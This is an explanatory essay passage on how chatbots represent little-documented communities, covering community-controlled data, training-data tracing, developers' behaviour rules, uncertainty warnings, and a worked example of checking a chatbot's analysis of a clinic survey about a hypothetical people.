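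One alternative is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as short linked statements, such as "Tarrel – fast in – autumn". Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière test knowledge graphs on questions about Latin America in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026), and point out that they give tighter control over what enters the prompt. A Tarrel elder could check 50 such statements in an evening. The format suits calendars better than histories because it has no natural place for families' disagreements about what happened.

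### Data that communities collect and control

Where no written record exists, someone has to create one. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted to transcribe decades of recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, and within ten days it had about 310 hours of speech matched to text. It used this data to build speech recognition software, which it later reported was 92 per cent accurate in Māori.

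Masakhane, a network of researchers across Africa, builds datasets and software for African languages. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), its members created a collection of translated news in 16 languages and found that the best strategy was to train a large existing model further on a small amount of high-quality translation. Small communities could benefit from this approach, since a few dozen volunteers could produce a few thousand sentences. It helps less with the Tarrel's customs, because a model can translate a sentence about a heavy house without learning what "heavy house" means.

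The third project is an archive called Ara Irititja, which isn't meant to fill gaps in chatbots. The Pitjantjatjara Council, which had gone to court over Charles Mountford's book, started it in 1994. It has brought home tens of thousands of photographs, recordings and documents that outsiders had taken away. People in the communities can add names and stories to an item, and the software can limit sensitive material to, for example, senior men or senior women.

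The best-known statement of the thinking behind such projects is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The letters stand for:

- **Collective benefit**: the people whom the data describes should gain from its use.
- **Authority to control**: they should decide who may use it and how.
- **Responsibility**: those who use it should show how they are supporting the community.
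- **Ethics**: the community's rights and wellbeing should come first, including in later uses that nobody planned.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote the CARE principles to complement an older set called FAIR, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets conflict when a community decides that some data should be hard to find.

Te Hiku faced a version of this conflict. It refused to release its recordings for unrestricted use and wrote a licence, based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), that requires any use to benefit Māori. Then in 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web. OpenAI's paper lists 1,381 hours of that audio as Māori, more than four times what the volunteers had recorded. Some of those hours may not be Māori, since OpenAI found that most of its supposedly Welsh translation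 data was English. Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had taken the language without asking the people it belongs to.

A company that wants to include Māori could reasonably reply that if speech software works only for languages whose speakers have signed a licence, most small languages will go without it for years. Many Māori speakers presumably want their phones to understand them, whoever made the software. Te Hiku's supporters answer that a people whose children were once punished at school for speaking their language should not have to buy it back as a product. Both arguments seem partly sound, and a community could reasonably choose either course.

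The Tarrel have some choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. If the teacher posts her account on the open web, it may reach many models, but she can't withdraw it from one that has already learned from it. If she lends it to the clinic's retrieval collection, she can take it back the next day, but only that clinic's chatbot will use it. The Tarrel could also write test questions and keep the answers private. That would show a developer how badly its model does without revealing the answers, though the questions themselves would reveal some of what the Tarrel know.

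When a community has control, someone also has to decide on its behalf. The 24-year-old with the job offer may not want the elders to choose which account of family duty goes into the archive. CARE gives authority to the group and leaves the group to settle its own disagreements.

### Tracing an answer to the training text

None of this shows the nurse where a particular sentence came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) helps with this by finding word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training corpus as well as the models.

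OLMoTrace depends on a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching 4.6 trillion positions this way takes only about 42 steps. OLMoTrace searches for text from the whole answer and keeps the longest stretches that appear in the corpus. It discards those made up of common words, then displays the documents that contain the rest, with the most relevant first.

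Suppose an OLMo model wrote that the dam "brought light and opportunity to the valley's scattered hamlets". The nurse could click on the phrase and, within seconds, find the ministry's press release in the model's training data. The chatbot could not reliably give her this information about its own training data.

A match shows only that the words were in the corpus. The model might have produced them without that document, and the document might be wrong. OLMoTrace can also miss the real source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces, but on longer ones it scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Ordinary paraphrase would probably break up matches in the same way.

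Tracing also cannot show what an answer left out, because the tool can only match text that is there. The index is more useful than the tool for finding gaps. Anyone can use it to search an open corpus for "the house is heavy", and a count of two is direct evidence that the model had little chance to learn the phrase.

Outsiders cannot search a training corpus that its developer keeps secret. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to generate cultural facts, and acknowledges that it could not determine whether the training text had systematic gaps or trace any of the facts to a source. Developers of closed models could run such searches on request without publishing the corpus, but a community would have to trust the results.

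### What developers' rules ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their chatbots should behave. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, in January 2026 and also uses it in training. It describes a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". On contested questions, it calls for "balanced perspectives where relevant" but rules out deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy. It also warns that a chatbot talking to so many people could contribute to a "homogenization of views".

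The constitution allows Claude to answer from within a tradition when the context makes the framework clear. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The constitution asks for more care where harm is possible, as with alternative medicine. By these rules, Claude could describe how Tarrel healers treat a fever in the healers' own terms, but should be more careful with a parent who is about to give a child the tea.

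OpenAI rewrote its rules for models in October 2026 and announced them in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that honesty in the new version includes being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about", and that care includes "following relevant social and professional norms". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Under the rules, models should also use what they know of a user's context without overgeneralising from it.

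Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in substance to the old one. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asked models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly and give more weight to well-supported ones. It also allowed localisation to adjust a chatbot's default manners for a country, but not to override the more important rules.

These aims are sensible, but they don't resolve the hard cases. Weighting views by their support in reliable sources favours whoever publishes most, which in the valley is the ministry. The phrase "relevant social norms" doesn't settle whether the young woman or her household should decide about the job. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

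The effect of a published rule still has to be measured. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models complied with the Model Spec in roughly 85 to 90 per cent of cases, but that score covers the whole document and doesn't show how often the models admit ignorance about small communities. The rules on uncertainty also depend on the model having some internal sign of doubt. When it classifies a heavy house as "low mood", it may have no such sign, because the label fits perfectly into the categories it already uses.

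### Warnings that help and warnings that don't

Readers can benefit when a chatbot expresses doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom had help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

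Steyvers and colleagues also found that when the wording of an explanation matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both experiments varied how unsure an answer sounded. A sentence such as "This account comes from the ministry, and I have nothing written by the families" should be more useful, because it identifies the gap and shows the reader whom to ask, but neither experiment tested one.

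A warning on every answer would be much less useful. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about local communities and 40 are wrong.

| Which answers carry a warning | Wrong answers among those with a warning | Wrong answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 of 100 |
| All of them | 40 of 100 | – |
| The 40 on which the model has least information | 30 of 40 | 10 of 60 |

In the first two cases, a nurse with time to check 40 answers would have to choose them at random and would find about 16 of the errors. In the third, she would find 30. Putting a warning on every answer therefore helps her no more than giving no warnings, and it gives her more to read.

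It may also do harm. Research on false news offers a rough comparison. In 2019 Katherine Clayton and colleagues reported that a general warning about misleading articles made people believe true headlines less as well. Specific warnings can also mislead. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe unlabelled false ones, perhaps because they assumed somebody had checked them. If people respond to warnings about chatbot answers the same way, the ten unmarked errors in the last row would become more convincing.

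Naming a culture in the prompt often brings out knowledge that a model wouldn't otherwise use, but it can also encourage stereotypes. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to the same prompts, repeated 30 times, with and without the culture named. Naming it made the answers more local, but also less varied and more stereotyped. Directly adjusting the model's internal activity gave local answers with fewer stereotypes, though ordinary users can't do that. GPT-4o judged which answers were stereotyped, so the result depends partly on what it learned about each culture.

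Models don't always stereotype the cultures they describe. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), two native speakers assessed 30 statements that models had supplied about weddings and deaths in Egypt, China, Indonesia and Japan. In most cases they didn't find the statements stereotyped or overgeneralised. The sample is very small, and all four countries have a large written record, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would write about a Tarrel funeral.

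### Two analyses of the clinic's survey

The nurse can't change how a model was trained, but she can change what she asks it for and how she reports the result. Suppose she gives the chatbot her 200 Tarrel answers, asks for the main reasons that people miss appointments, and gets this:

> Travel (75 of 200) and low mood (60) are the main barriers for Tarrel patients. Low mood is 50 per cent more common among them than among other townspeople (40 of 200). This reflects the lasting trauma of resettlement and a culture in which people rarely discuss mental health. The clinic should offer free bus passes and screen Tarrel patients for depression.

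It is short, clear and easy to act on. But it presents labels as if they were the patients' own words, and its third sentence explains a difference that doesn't exist, using reasons no patient gave. Nothing in it would prompt a reader to open the survey file.

To do better, she could ask the chatbot to quote the words behind each label, to answer "unclear" where it can't, and to list any background knowledge separately. A simple text search would then catch invented quotations. It wouldn't catch the misreading of the heavy house, because the patients really did write that phrase, so she would also have to read some of the answers. She reads all 87 that the chatbot put under "low mood" or "other", and a random 25 of the rest. Her report might then be:

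> We asked 200 Tarrel patients what makes it hard to come to the clinic. A chatbot sorted the answers by main reason, and we corrected its labels after reading 112 of the answers. We chose the categories, and other people might have grouped the answers differently. Patients mentioned travel (75), low mood (40), work or childcare (38), a "heavy" house (20) and staff who mock their accent (12). Fifteen gave other reasons. The chatbot had counted "the house is heavy" as low mood, but seven of the 20 patients who used the phrase explained that someone had died and that the household stays at home for forty days. The other 13 did not explain it. We have given the phrase its own category for now. The chatbot also attributed low mood to resettlement and to a reluctance to discuss mental health. We removed both explanations because no patient who described low mood mentioned either. It counted 40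 cases of low mood among 200 other townspeople, which suggests no difference between the groups, but we have not checked those labels. We read only 25 of the 113 answers about travel, work or childcare. One patient avoids the bus because it passes the reservoir, so a bus pass would not help, and there may be others like this. A Tarrel reader should tell us whether a "heavy" house always means mourning, whether grieving patients might also want help with low mood, whether a nurse may phone or visit during the forty days, and whether we may print the phrase at all.

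The second report leads to different decisions. The clinic would talk to its receptionist, find out how to get insulin to a household in mourning, and drop the idea that the Tarrel are unusually depressed. The second report may also be wrong in places, but a reader can see where to look for the errors.

*LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) recommends further precautions that take little effort. Researchers should save the prompts, settings and full outputs, because the same request can produce different results on another day. They should also check that a file is not too long for the model to process at once, since a chatbot may drop part of it without notice. Salgado and colleagues treat a model's output as material for the researcher to interpret. They suggest reading the developer's documentation for signs of whose perspectives dominate the training text,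 much as one would read a positionality statement, though some models have no such documentation.

A chatbot can still be useful as a critic. Nickels (2024), in *Research finds Large Language Models are biased*, describes a pilot study in which models analysed an Australian welfare scandal. Short instructions such as "Be Sceptical!" brought their labels closer to those of human researchers, and the models helped identify things the researchers might have overlooked. The nurse could therefore ask the chatbot for three other ways to group the same answers. If it suggested "reasons to do with the home" and "reasons to do with the clinic", she might notice the receptionist sooner.

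The better report takes more work. At three minutes each, 112 answers take between five and six hours, and a Tarrel reader would need about another hour for the 20 heavy houses. The clinic should pay her for that hour and, if it can, ask a second person too, because she may know how her own family mourns but not how families at the other end of the valley mourned.
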